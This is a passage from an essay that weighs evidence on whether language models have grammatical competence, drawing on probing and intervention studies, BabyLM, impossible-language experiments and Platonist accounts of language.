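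Critics have since turned to harder questions. In 2025 the linguist Elliot Murphy and colleagues, including Dentella, Günther and Leivada, argued that ChatGPT does not represent fundamental principles of linguistic structure. In one prompt, they told the model to pretend that "glart" meant both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical.

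The answer depends on which words are nouns and which are verbs. The first three can form a phrase meaning "glarts that glarts please", just as "mice cats chase" means "mice that cats chase". That phrase is plural, so in ordinary English the verb after it would be "glart" rather than "glarts". Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, write that they were unsure how to answer, because the prompt does not specify whether the new verb takes an object or which of the creatures does the pleasing. They put the question to the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude in early 2026 and thought the replies excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer might change if the new verb's subject and object were reversed relative to those of "please".

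Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked the most fanciful prompt in the study, and they do not recommend judging models by single prompts. Another prompt told the model to draw a tree, following Chomsky's current theory, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". That string has three subjects but only two verbs, so a good answer would first have to reject it as ungrammatical. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old uses language very competently but cannot draw a parse tree either.

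He is right that a speaker need not be a linguist, but the point also applies to successes. Futrell and Mahowald note that a model may answer questions about grammar using a quite different process from the one it uses to write ordinary text. Claude's good answer about glarts is therefore not evidence of the grammar behind its everyday sentences.

### Right answers from simple tricks

One weakness of minimal pairs is that a model may pass them with little or no knowledge of grammar. BLiMP is a widely used collection of about 67,000 English pairs. Futrell and Mahowald report that a simple model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on some parts of it, though not as well as a neural network. BLiMP does not control for how common those short sequences are. If the bad sentence of a pair contains "these cat", for example, a model can reject it just because the two words rarely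 occur together.

English speakers turn "The dog can bark" into the question "Can the dog bark?" Two rules would account for this. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that has slept can bark". The hierarchical rule produces "Can the dog that has slept bark?" and the linear rule produces "Has the dog that slept can bark?", which no English speaker would say. In 2018 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on examples that fitted both rules, and the networks learned the linear rule.

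In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, so that no bias towards hierarchy could come from earlier exposure to language. They compared five training objectives, including next-word prediction, converting one sequence into another, and sorting sentences into classes. Futrell and Mahowald report that the transformers trained on next-word prediction learned the hierarchical rule from the same data on which McCoy's networks had gone wrong.

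The group also ran a version of the experiment with subject-verb agreement. They trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". A learner could conclude either that verbs agree with their subjects or that they agree with the noun just before them, since the two rules never conflicted. When tested on sentences where the rules did conflict, the networks favoured "is" after "The key to the cabinets", as people do.

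The networks could not have memorised this, because the training text contained no example of it. Futrell and Mahowald connect the result with Bayesian learning, in which a learner prefers the grammar that best accounts for all the data, so evidence about one construction affects what it infers about others. The experiments used small networks and artificial text, so they do not show what rule GPT-2 or Claude follows. But they do undermine the idea that a network trained to predict the next word must learn only rules about word order.

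### Erasing grammatical number

Testing the structure requirement means looking inside the model. At each layer, a transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these vectors. For grammatical number, it can be as simple as

p(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

where r is the vector for a word, θ and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe can tell singular nouns from plural ones, the vectors contain the information.

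A model may not use the information that researchers can find in its vectors. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the vectors and observe the output, a method called causal intervention.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used sentences from Wikipedia and hid the verb, as in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT passes if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

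They first trained a probe for number. Its θ marks a direction in the space of vectors, and they removed whatever part of each vector lay along that direction:

r′ = r − (θ · r / |θ|²) θ

Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe of this kind could tell singular from plural. For nouns, they had to remove between 17 and 70 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. Here is how far BERT's accuracy fell, in percentage points, when they erased number at a given layer:

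| Layer | Number erased from the subject noun | Number erased at the position of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

In its early layers, BERT relies on the grammatical number stored at the noun's position. By layer 9, that information has already reached the verb's position, so from then on erasing it at the noun does not lower performance, but erasing it at the verb does. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Beyond the input layer, this never lowered performance by more than one point, so damage to the vectors alone does not explain the loss from erasing grammatical number.

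They also blocked attention between particular words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to it. Most of the information therefore travels from the noun to the verb through other words in the sentence. BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, since erasing the verbs' code from a noun had no effect.

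This is good evidence that BERT chooses verbs using an internal record of the noun's number. Lasri and colleagues do not claim that it shows syntactic ability. To pick "goes", BERT must use the number of "boy" and not of "keys", and the experiment does not show how BERT identifies the subject.

### One mechanism for several constructions

Filler-gap sentences provide a more direct test of abstract structure. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes before it, so the usual object position after "ate" is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. The cleft sentence "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has a gap in the same place. Dupre's sentence about the team that the millionaire bought also has a gap. Many theories of grammar hold that such constructions share an underlying structure, even though they look different.

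Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for that shared structure in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. They started from pairs such as these:

- "I know who the man liked", after which the sentence can end with a full stop.
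- "I know that the man liked", after which it needs an object, such as "him".

The researchers ran the model on both strings and then replaced one component of the second string's vector with the same component from the first. If b is the vector from the second string, s the vector from the first, and a the direction in question, the new vector is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

The swap changes only the component of b along a. The researchers trained a, keeping the model itself fixed, so that the swap would make the model predict a full stop where it had predicted "him".

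Finding such a direction for one construction would not prove much, because the researchers had trained it to produce that effect. So they trained a direction on sentences from six of the constructions and tested whether it carried over to the seventh. They also ran two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other used verbs such as "ran" and "liked", after which the model chooses between the same two continuations, a full stop and "him", but for a different reason.

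The direction carried over to the construction left out of training. At every position tested in one-clause sentences, the swap affected the filler-gap constructions, including that one, significantly more than either control. At the final verb, its effect did not differ significantly between constructions used in training and the one left out. The pattern held in models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

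Other results fit less well with a neat abstract rule. The effect was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy. For example, a direction trained on "who" worked better on other sentences about people than on sentences with "what". On the study's scale, the average effect at the final verb was about 9, and a match in animacy accounted for about 4 of that. Standard accounts of English gaps don't include animacy.

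Frequency also mattered, since directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones more than the reverse. A sample of 16,622 sentences from the web contained 308 embedded questions ("I know who the man liked") but only 20 clefts and 6 pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …"). Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions occur often enough for the model to develop a robust way of handling them, which it reuses for rare ones. Relative clauses, the most common construction with 504 examples, were an exception. Their directions transferred little to the others, perhaps because relative clauses differ from them in too many other respects.

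Transfer was poorest from sentences with one embedded clause to sentences with two. A direction trained on "I know who the man liked" worked on the opening words of "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", which could also begin a sentence with only one embedded clause. It lost its effect around "said" and recovered only as the model approached "liked". A purely modular grammar would handle the gap the same way however many clauses separated it from "who".

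*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a follow-up that applies the method to smaller models, takes the study as evidence of a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally. That seems fair. The study supports the ordinary structure requirement more strongly than the work on number does, because the model links a filler to its gap by similar means in sentences that share few words. It does not support the strict version, because the experiment found a signal that a gap is due, not the silent copy of the filler at the gap that Dupre's theory posits. Boguraev and colleagues also note that human grammar may be just as untidy, in which case the effects of animacy and frequency would not count against the model. Their sentences were all in English and came from templates.

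### Who did what to whom

Bolhuis and colleagues require that a speaker's grammatical structures determine what sentences mean. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but describe events with the roles reversed. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event as the first sentence, in the passive voice.

In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 sentences of this type, with several variants of each, and ran them through BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared the models' internal vectors for whole sentences. The two active sentences about lawyers and authors had more similar vectors than the active and the passive that describe the same event, so overall similarity depended more on form and wording than on meaning. A second experiment, with more constructions, found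 little information about the roles in any part of the vectors. But some attention heads, which carry information between words, did capture the roles reliably, whatever the construction. The researchers conclude that the models can extract who did what to whom, but that this information only weakly influences their representation of the sentence.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) made a similar comparison with the brain in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, in six groups that reused the same words, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar the models' vectors were, then checked whether the two measures were correlated.

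Across all 5,778 pairs they did, for every kind of model. This is not surprising, since most pairs differ in their words. The 918 pairs from within the same group are the hard cases, because they share most of their words but often differ in who did what. The study also had 502 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The correlations for the hard cases were:

| Model | With activity in the brain's language areas | With people's ratings |
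|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The transformers matched the brain better than a model that ignores word order, but worse than the two models that label roles explicitly. This is evidence for Resnik's view that brains and language models need not work alike.

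The comparison with brain data is weak evidence that transformers do not grasp the roles. All the correlations with the brain are small, and people's own ratings of sentence similarity barely correlated with the brain data, so it is unclear how much of sentence meaning the scans captured. The model in the bottom row also relies on GPT-4, a transformer, to label who did what. GPT-4's own ratings of how similar the sentences were correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. Fodor and colleagues claim that transformers do not combine roles and word meanings into one representation as the brain does, but stress that they have not shown that transformers fail to represent roles.

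### "Airplanes Aren't Birds"

Callegari and Simonsen (2026) raise an objection that applies to nearly all of this work. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models: Airplanes Aren't Birds*, they argue that linguists designed their tests to reveal human competence. Language models do not acquire language as people do and, they argue, lack competence in the human sense. Birds and airplanes fly by very different means, and similar sentences likewise need not come from similar processes. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests as measurements of what a model does, but not as evidence about its competence.

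Part of this is right. Linguists can treat a speaker's judgements as evidence about the speaker's grammar because they already have reason to think the speaker has one. Whether a language model has a grammar is still in question, and a high score on BLiMP cannot establish that it does, since models that merely count word sequences also have partial success on the test.

But Callegari and Simonsen also need the premise that models lack competence in the human sense. If that means they lack the human language faculty, it is true on the biological definition. If it means that models have no internal system of grammatical structure, it is an empirical claim, and the way models learn does not settle it. Researchers also designed the interventions on BERT and Pythia for models rather than people. They can erase grammatical number at one stage of a model's processing and see which verb it produces,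 which they cannot do with a human speaker. So if competence means having an internal system of grammatical structure, the evidence about a model can be more direct than the evidence about a person.

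## Does it matter how a model learned, or what else it could learn?

Some critics could accept that a language model has grammatical structure inside it and still deny that its competence is like a human's, because models train on far more words than a child hears and may be able to learn languages that no human could.

Nobody disputes that language models learn from far more words than children do. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) estimate how long a child would take to hear a model's training text, assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day and that a token is roughly a word. A child would need 730 years for GPT-2's training text and more than 820,000 years for that of LLaMA-3.2-3b, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024.

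The claim about impossible languages is more contentious. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that children learn fast because an innate bias limits the languages they consider, and that models learn slowly, and can learn impossible languages, because they lack this bias.

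### The poverty of the stimulus

The idea that children need such a bias rests on an argument that linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. For example, English speakers accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" and "Who did you say loves Sue?", but most reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", though nobody teaches children this. Ziv and colleagues cite the linguist Colin Phillips's counts from 11,308 utterances that adults addressed to children. The question word stood for the subject of the inner clause 13 times, never with "that", and for something else 161 times, twice with "that". At the latter rate, a child would expect to hear "that" in far fewer than one of the 13, so hearing none is little evidence that the sentence is bad.

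The argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Children come to know a certain rule of their language.
2. The speech they hear fits that rule and some other rules about equally well.
3. A learner with no innate bias specific to language would not reliably arrive at the right rule from such speech.
4. So children have an innate bias specific to language.

Language models are mainly useful for challenging the premise about learners. That premise covers every learner without a language-specific bias, so one such learner that succeeds on a child's input would refute it. Models can help a little with the premise about what children hear, because a model trained on the same speech might pick up indirect evidence from other constructions, which counting sentences of one type may miss. Only studies of children can test the premise about what children know.

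Both sides agree that a learner needs some inductive bias, because any set of sentences fits many grammars, but they disagree about whether that bias has to be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald describe how machine learning has changed this dispute. Theorists used to think that a learner must have a small range of hypotheses, or it would memorise its data instead of generalising. As engineers made networks larger, performance on new data got worse at first, as the theory predicted, but improved again past a certain size. The current explanation is that very flexible networks strongly favour simple hypotheses, even though they could represent complicated ones. A general preference for simplicity might therefore explain some of what Chomsky attributed to universal grammar.

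Some linguists doubted the argument long before language models existed. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, says that nobody ever carried it out properly. Chomsky's favourite example was the rule for forming questions such as "Can the dog that has slept bark?" He claimed that children do not hear the sentences that would reveal the rule, but Müller cites work by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz that found him wrong about this. In 2009 Rens Bod showed that a program could learn the rule even without those sentences, from the frequencies of fragments of sentence trees. Müller concludes that language models differ too much from brains to refute Chomsky, but that their success makes his claims about innateness less plausible.

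The small transformers that learned hierarchical rules from artificial English also count against the premise about learners, but their training text was much tidier than real speech. Ziv and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which networks trained on real speech to children did not learn the hierarchical rule for questions. A fair test of the premise requires a model that learns from something like what a child hears.

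### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tries to do roughly that. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants in the competition's "Strict" track train a model on fewer than 100 million words, and those in "Strict-Small" on fewer than 10 million. Ziv and colleagues equate these limits with about nine years and one year of a child's experience. The aim is partly practical, since training on trillions of words is very expensive.

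*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) reports that the best early BabyLM systems came close to Llama 2, a far larger model, and to human scores on tests of grammar and language understanding. But many of the top systems went through their small training text hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the challenge now allows ten passes over the data but sets no limit on computing power.

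In 2025 the organisers ranked performance on language tasks separately from resemblance to people. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in blanks, as BERT does, and changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong systems combined blank-filling with next-word prediction. Blank-filling may be good engineering, but it lets a model use the words after a gap as well as those before it, which is less like listening to speech. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

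The training data are not very childlike either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first BabyLM collections was developmentally plausible, meaning the kind of language a child might encounter. It also cites a study of English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. Every BabyLM model also learns from text, where the words are already separated, while an infant has to find them in the sound.

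BabyLM shows that a model can learn a good deal of English grammar from 10 or 100 million words, but it doesn't settle whether a model can also learn the subtle rules that poverty of the stimulus arguments rely on. Ziv and colleagues tested eight models, including two BabyLM entrants, on three of these rules. One concerns questions that leave a gap in each of two joined clauses. "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" is grammatical, but it becomes ungrammatical with "Ann" after "loved". A model passed an item if, after "loved", it gave "yesterday" a higher probability than "Ann". Another was the rule about "that". On all three rules, seven of the eight models preferred the ungrammatical version in the great majority of cases. Only LLaMA, which was trained on 820,000 years' worth of text, did better.

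Ziv and colleagues call their standard lenient because even a tiny preference for the right word counts as success, but it is strict in one respect. "Loved" usually has an object after it, so a model might learn that the question makes "yesterday" more likely and still give "Ann" a higher probability. The crossed design that researchers use for "are" and "is" would distinguish such a model from one that hasn't learned the effect of the question. The results still count against the claim that BabyLM has already refuted the argument, because nobody has shown that a model trained on about as many words as a child hears learns these rules. Suzuki and Sugawara mention a 2025 study in which chatbots judged some similar constructions well, but chatbots have read far more than any child.

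### Impossible versions of English

Chomsky thought that a theory of universal grammar would let linguists design languages that the human language faculty could not acquire. His followers' usual examples are languages whose rules count words, such as one that puts the marker for a verb's number exactly four words after the verb. No known human language has such a rule.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, noticed that the critics who said models learn such languages easily cited only one experiment. It was an earlier study by Mitchell and Bowers, who had used recurrent networks. Kallini and colleagues made a wider range of impossible languages by altering English text. Here is roughly what their alterations do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", though in most cases they moved tokens rather than whole words:

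| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy cleans bookshelf his He very |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | the same reordering for every six-word sentence, another for every seven-word sentence |
| Shuffle within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even and odd positions separated | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
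| Number marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

They trained a separate GPT-2 model of the smallest size on each language, using the BabyLM collection of about 100 million words. Training took 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text, and they repeated it five times from different random starting weights. Then they measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences of its own language. For a sentence s with n tokens, perplexity is

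P(s)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, so a lower perplexity means the model predicts the language better.

Ordinary English always had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by shuffles fixed by sentence length, and then by shuffles within groups, which were easier the smaller the group. The differences were much smaller for the languages that linguists care about most. Reversed English was close to its English control, and Kallini and colleagues describe the differences among the languages with number markers as quite minimal.

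The model trained on the natural version, with the marker right after the verb, predicted the marker best, but the others also learned to expect it in the right place. To see how, the researchers ran each model on a sentence with a singular subject and on the same sentence with a plural one, and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two. In all three models, information about number stayed at the subject until about the third layer and then moved to the last word before the marker. This mechanism worked almost perfectly in the natural-version model after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than in the others. So GPT-2 can learn a counting rule in much the same way as a natural one, but less readily.

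Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference for English to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together. This helps a model trained to predict the next word, and it may also help human listeners, who likewise take in words one at a time.

The linguist Tim Hunter objects that the comparison of markers misses the point that linguists make about counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the natural version puts the marker next to the verb and the impossible version puts it four words away. A model might find the second harder only because of the distance. Human languages are full of rules that link distant words through phrases. What they lack is rules that link distant words by counting. A fair test would put the marker at a distance in both languages,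 as in these examples adapted from Hunter's:

- Counting rule: "He clean it with a big S red broom."
- Phrase rule: "He clean it S with a big red broom."

In the phrase version the marker comes after the verb's object, however long the object is, so "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S" is also correct. If models learned this language more easily than the counting one, they would share the human asymmetry. Hunter does not claim to know what the result would be, and he warns that automatic tools might struggle to produce the sentences. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) accept that phrase structure matters here and treat his proposal as future work.

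### Other languages, and languages that merely do not exist

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so that subject matter would not affect the results. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version throughout training. In Italian, a version with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped did very slightly better than the real language, but not significantly. For French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the real language's early advantages faded as training went on.

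When different languages were compared, perplexity did not reliably separate the real ones from the impossible ones. The models had higher perplexity on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in groups of three. A classifier given only the perplexities told real from impossible languages with a score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Children can learn Turkish but presumably not shuffled English, so perplexity does not measure what makes a language possible for humans.

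Yang and colleagues then changed only the order inside noun phrases. They trained models on sentences like "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot", which order the noun, number, determiner and adjective in a way no known language does. These versions had lower perplexity than the real languages in all four languages they tested, though the difference was significant only in English. They suggest that the altered text was more predictable because it always kept to one order, while real English usually puts the number before the adjective but allows "a beautiful five days". English with its own usual order strictly enforced also had lower perplexity than real English. On a second test, which measured how firmly each model preferred the order it had learned, models trained on the real languages did better than those trained on the unattested orders.

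Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, nearly always have prepositions, while languages that put it after, like Japanese, tend to have postpositions. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke one such pattern at a time, for example by changing "in the house" to "the house in" in English. The models were often slower to learn the altered English and Japanese, but ended up about as good on some measures. The researchers take this as tentative evidence that biases not specific to language could explain part of the pattern in human languages. They also acknowledge that errors in the altered text might be responsible. When people checked samples, 59% of the swaps in English between "be" and what follows it were right, compared with 74% to 96% for the other four patterns.

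Ziv and colleagues altered English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew and found that their transformer learned some of the altered languages more easily than the real ones. Across the four, ease of learning did not cleanly separate attested languages from unattested ones.

Bowers and Mitchell argue that this literature vindicates Chomsky. They say that models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hard ones were either random or combined many random languages, one for each sentence length. They are right about the random shuffles, because any learner does badly where there is little to learn. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They conclude that finding a language that models learn badly proves nothing. But the same theorems count against the 2023 newspaper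 article, which described these programs as unlimited in what they can learn.

Their positive case, that success with some impossible languages falsifies models as an account of human learning, depends on knowing that people could not learn those languages. This is far from obvious for reversed English, because reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, and Japanese puts many words in the opposite order from English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible, which makes the ranking of impossible languages by Kallini and colleagues arbitrary. Direct evidence is hard to get because, as Kallini and Potts point out, raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

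Together, the experiments refute the claim that models learn everything with equal ease, at least for small transformers. These models favour languages in which related words are close together and order is consistent. Human languages tend to have the first property, so the models often favour them. But the preference does not match the division between human and non-human languages, and nobody has yet shown that the models favour rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words, which is the preference that matters most to Chomsky's followers.

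### What a learning experiment can prove

Suppose that a future BabyLM entrant did learn the rule about "that" from a child's share of speech. Suzuki and Sugawara explain what would follow by comparing language models with a model from economics. In 1971 Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours, say under a third, were of its own kind. The counters ended up sharply segregated. This gave people a reason to doubt their belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice, even though Schelling did not try to show that the grid resembled a real city and nobody learned from it why any actual city is divided.

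Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the real cause. Models used this way are called modal models because they help show what is possible or necessary. The poverty of the stimulus is the modal claim that children could not learn certain rules without an innate linguistic bias. A language model that learned those rules without such a bias would be a counterexample, even if it worked nothing like a child. It would show that the bias is unnecessary, but children might still have it and use it.

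Suzuki and Sugawara think a how-actually explanation needs much more. The model must take the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly, including which sentences slow them down, and its internal workings must correspond to the brain's. They judge that current models fall short on both counts. They accuse Chomsky's side of dismissing models for not being how-actually explanations, and enthusiasts such as Piantadosi of treating a how-possibly explanation as a how-actually one.

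The comparison with Schelling is helpful, but a counterexample must meet the conditions of the claim it opposes. A model trained on a million years' worth of text does not show what a child can learn in a few years. A model with built-in knowledge of grammar does not show this either, because the claim is about learners that lack such knowledge. Suzuki and Sugawara add that people with the relevant background knowledge must find the scenario credible, which is why the thousands of passes through the BabyLM text matter.

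A model's failure to learn a rule proves less than a success would. Ziv and colleagues find that seven models do not learn a rule, which shows only that those seven did not learn it from those data. The premise about learners covers all learners without a linguistic bias, and a better learner may turn up. Ziv and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They conclude that current models do not support the less biased theories of human language, not that those theories are false. They also complain, fairly, that supporters of those theories rarely spell them out.

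Kallini and Potts hope to establish more than a bare possibility by changing the models. Most current models, unlike people, can recall long stretches of earlier text almost perfectly. If models with weaker memories were better at separating possible from impossible languages, that would be some evidence that limited memory shapes human language too. To draw that conclusion, researchers would need to state how a model's memory corresponds to a person's.

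### Whether history should count

All of this concerns how learning works, which leaves open whether learning matters to competence. On the cognitive view, a language is an internal state, and we can ask whether somebody is in that state without asking how they got there. A man who takes forty years to learn French, with ten times the lessons his classmates needed, still speaks French. Resnik's aliens used far more text than a child does, but it would be strange to deny, for that reason alone, that they know English.

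What else a speaker could learn seems to matter even less. An extra talent for learning languages with rules based on counting words would not make someone's English defective. People may have a little of this talent. Hunter allows that a person might learn a simple counting rule in the laboratory, perhaps with mental abilities other than the language faculty, and nobody would conclude that the person had lost their native language.

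Still, someone who cares only about the resulting state has a reason to look at how a learner got there. Learners with different biases can agree on every sentence they have met while following different rules, and so have different I-languages. The difference shows only on new cases. When a model needs vastly more data than a child to get the rule about "that" right, it is reasonable to suspect that it has pieced together many particular cases instead of finding the general rule. But this evidence is indirect. If researchers found the general rule at work in the finished model, as interventions have begun to show for gaps and agreement, its need for more data would no longer count against it.

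Others on the cognitive view, including Chomsky, care about how a speaker or model acquired its competence. His main puzzle is how every child reaches a mature I-language so quickly from so little evidence. If the language faculty is defined biologically, no BabyLM result could matter. If it is whatever starting state lets children do this, BabyLM is the right kind of test, and no model has passed it so far. The best entrants learn much of English grammar from a childhood's worth of words, but with more repetition than any child gets, and those Ziv and colleagues tested failed on the rules that were supposed to need the faculty. Someone who asks only about the state a model ends up in can ignore the 820,000 years and already credit a large model such as LLaMA with some of those rules, if its preferences turn out to rest on the right structure.

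## If a language is an abstract system, what is it to know one?

On the abstract view, a language is a system of expressions and meanings that exists whether or not anyone has learned it. Knowing a language is a relation that a person or a machine may have to that system, so disputes about how children and models learn are about the learners rather than the language itself.

### Sentences compared to numbers

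The philosopher Jerrold Katz set out this view in *Language and Other Abstract Objects* (1981) and defended it with the linguist Paul Postal in *Realism vs. Conceptualism in Linguistics* (1991). They compared sentences to numbers. The linguist Botha discusses their example "Flying planes can be dangerous" in *The Metaphysics Market* (1991), a mocking but detailed study of their position. An utterance of this sentence happens at some place and time, and could break a crystal glass if it were shrill enough. Linguists call utterances and inscriptions of a sentence tokens, and the sentence itself a type. Katz and Postal say that a type has no location. On their view, the sentence cannot be in Bethlehem, occur on Christmas Day or break anything.

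Platonists about language thought that Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance did not go far enough, because he had not also separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the language itself. They compared linguistics to arithmetic, which is separate from the study of how people calculate, and argued that linguists should study sentences and leave competence to psychologists.

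The philosopher David Lewis gave a sparer definition in "Languages and Language" (1975). A language is a function from strings of sounds or marks to meanings, which is to say a set of ordered pairs:

L = {(s₁, m₁), (s₂, m₂), (s₃, m₃), …}

The meaning of a statement can be a rule that determines the possible circumstances in which it is true. English pairs "The keys to the cabinet are at reception" with such a rule but assigns no meaning to the version with "is". Any function that pairs sentences with meanings in this way is a possible language, including countless ones that nobody has ever spoken. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, had already separated describing these possible languages from describing the psychological and social facts that make one of them the language of a person or population.

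### The arguments from number and necessity

English has infinitely many sentences, since it has no longest one, but people will only ever produce finitely many utterances. In *Philosophy of Linguistics*, Robert Stainton (2014) counts this among the facts that the abstract view explains best, because only types can be infinite in number.

A defender of the cognitive view can answer that a finite grammar in the head generates infinitely many sentences. Katz and Postal replied that neuroscientists might one day find a fixed limit on how long a sentence the brain's system allows, and linguists would then have to accept that English has a longest sentence. Pullum and Scholz (1997), in *Theoretical Linguistics and the Ontology of Linguistic Structure*, think this does not follow. A linguist who studies the mind could call the limit irrelevant to what she wants to explain and idealise it away,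 as physicists do with friction. That seems right, although the sentences beyond the limit would then belong only to her idealisation, since the brain's system would not allow them.

The other main argument concerns necessity. If "John killed Bill" is true, "Bill is dead" must be true. Katz and Postal argued that the meanings of these sentences can't be brain states, because facts about brains could have been different, and the entailment could then have failed.

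Pullum and Scholz reply that a sentence can exist contingently and still be a necessary truth, if it cannot both exist and fail to be true. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had objected that if sentences are inscriptions in brains, this makes "There are brain inscriptions" a necessary truth, because it cannot exist without being true. Pullum and Scholz answer that a sentence can exist in one possible world and describe another. "I do not exist" is true of every world without the speaker, though the speaker is not there to say it. Similarly, "There are brain inscriptions" exists in our world but is false of worlds without brains, so it is not a necessary truth.

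So neither argument requires anyone to accept abstract objects. Katz and Postal also argued by elimination, rejecting the ideas that sentences are physical marks or states of mind, but Pullum and Scholz point out that this leaves out other options, such as treating sentence types as useful fictions. In 2025 Postal published another book against Chomsky's account, *Generative Grammar's Grave Foundational Errors*, and the publisher's summary on LINGUIST List calls Chomsky's assumptions internally inconsistent. But a linguist can describe English as a function without deciding whether functions really exist, so Lewis's definition is useful either way.

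### Knowing something that has no effects

People can know that the keys are at reception because light from the keys reaches their eyes, or because someone who saw the keys told them. An abstract object doesn't reflect light or have any other effects, so it is hard to see how anyone could find out about it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same difficulty about numbers in 1973.

Katz accepted that abstract objects have no effects on us. According to Botha, Katz proposed instead that people have a faculty of intuition, which builds an internal representation of a sentence from innate ideas, including an idea of what an abstract object is. Esa Itkonen asked why these representations should fit objects that had no influence on them. Philip Carr asked how people came to have the innate idea of an abstract object, since abstract objects cannot have affected human evolution either. Katz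 and Postal admitted that it was hard to say what the "knowledge of" relation consists in.

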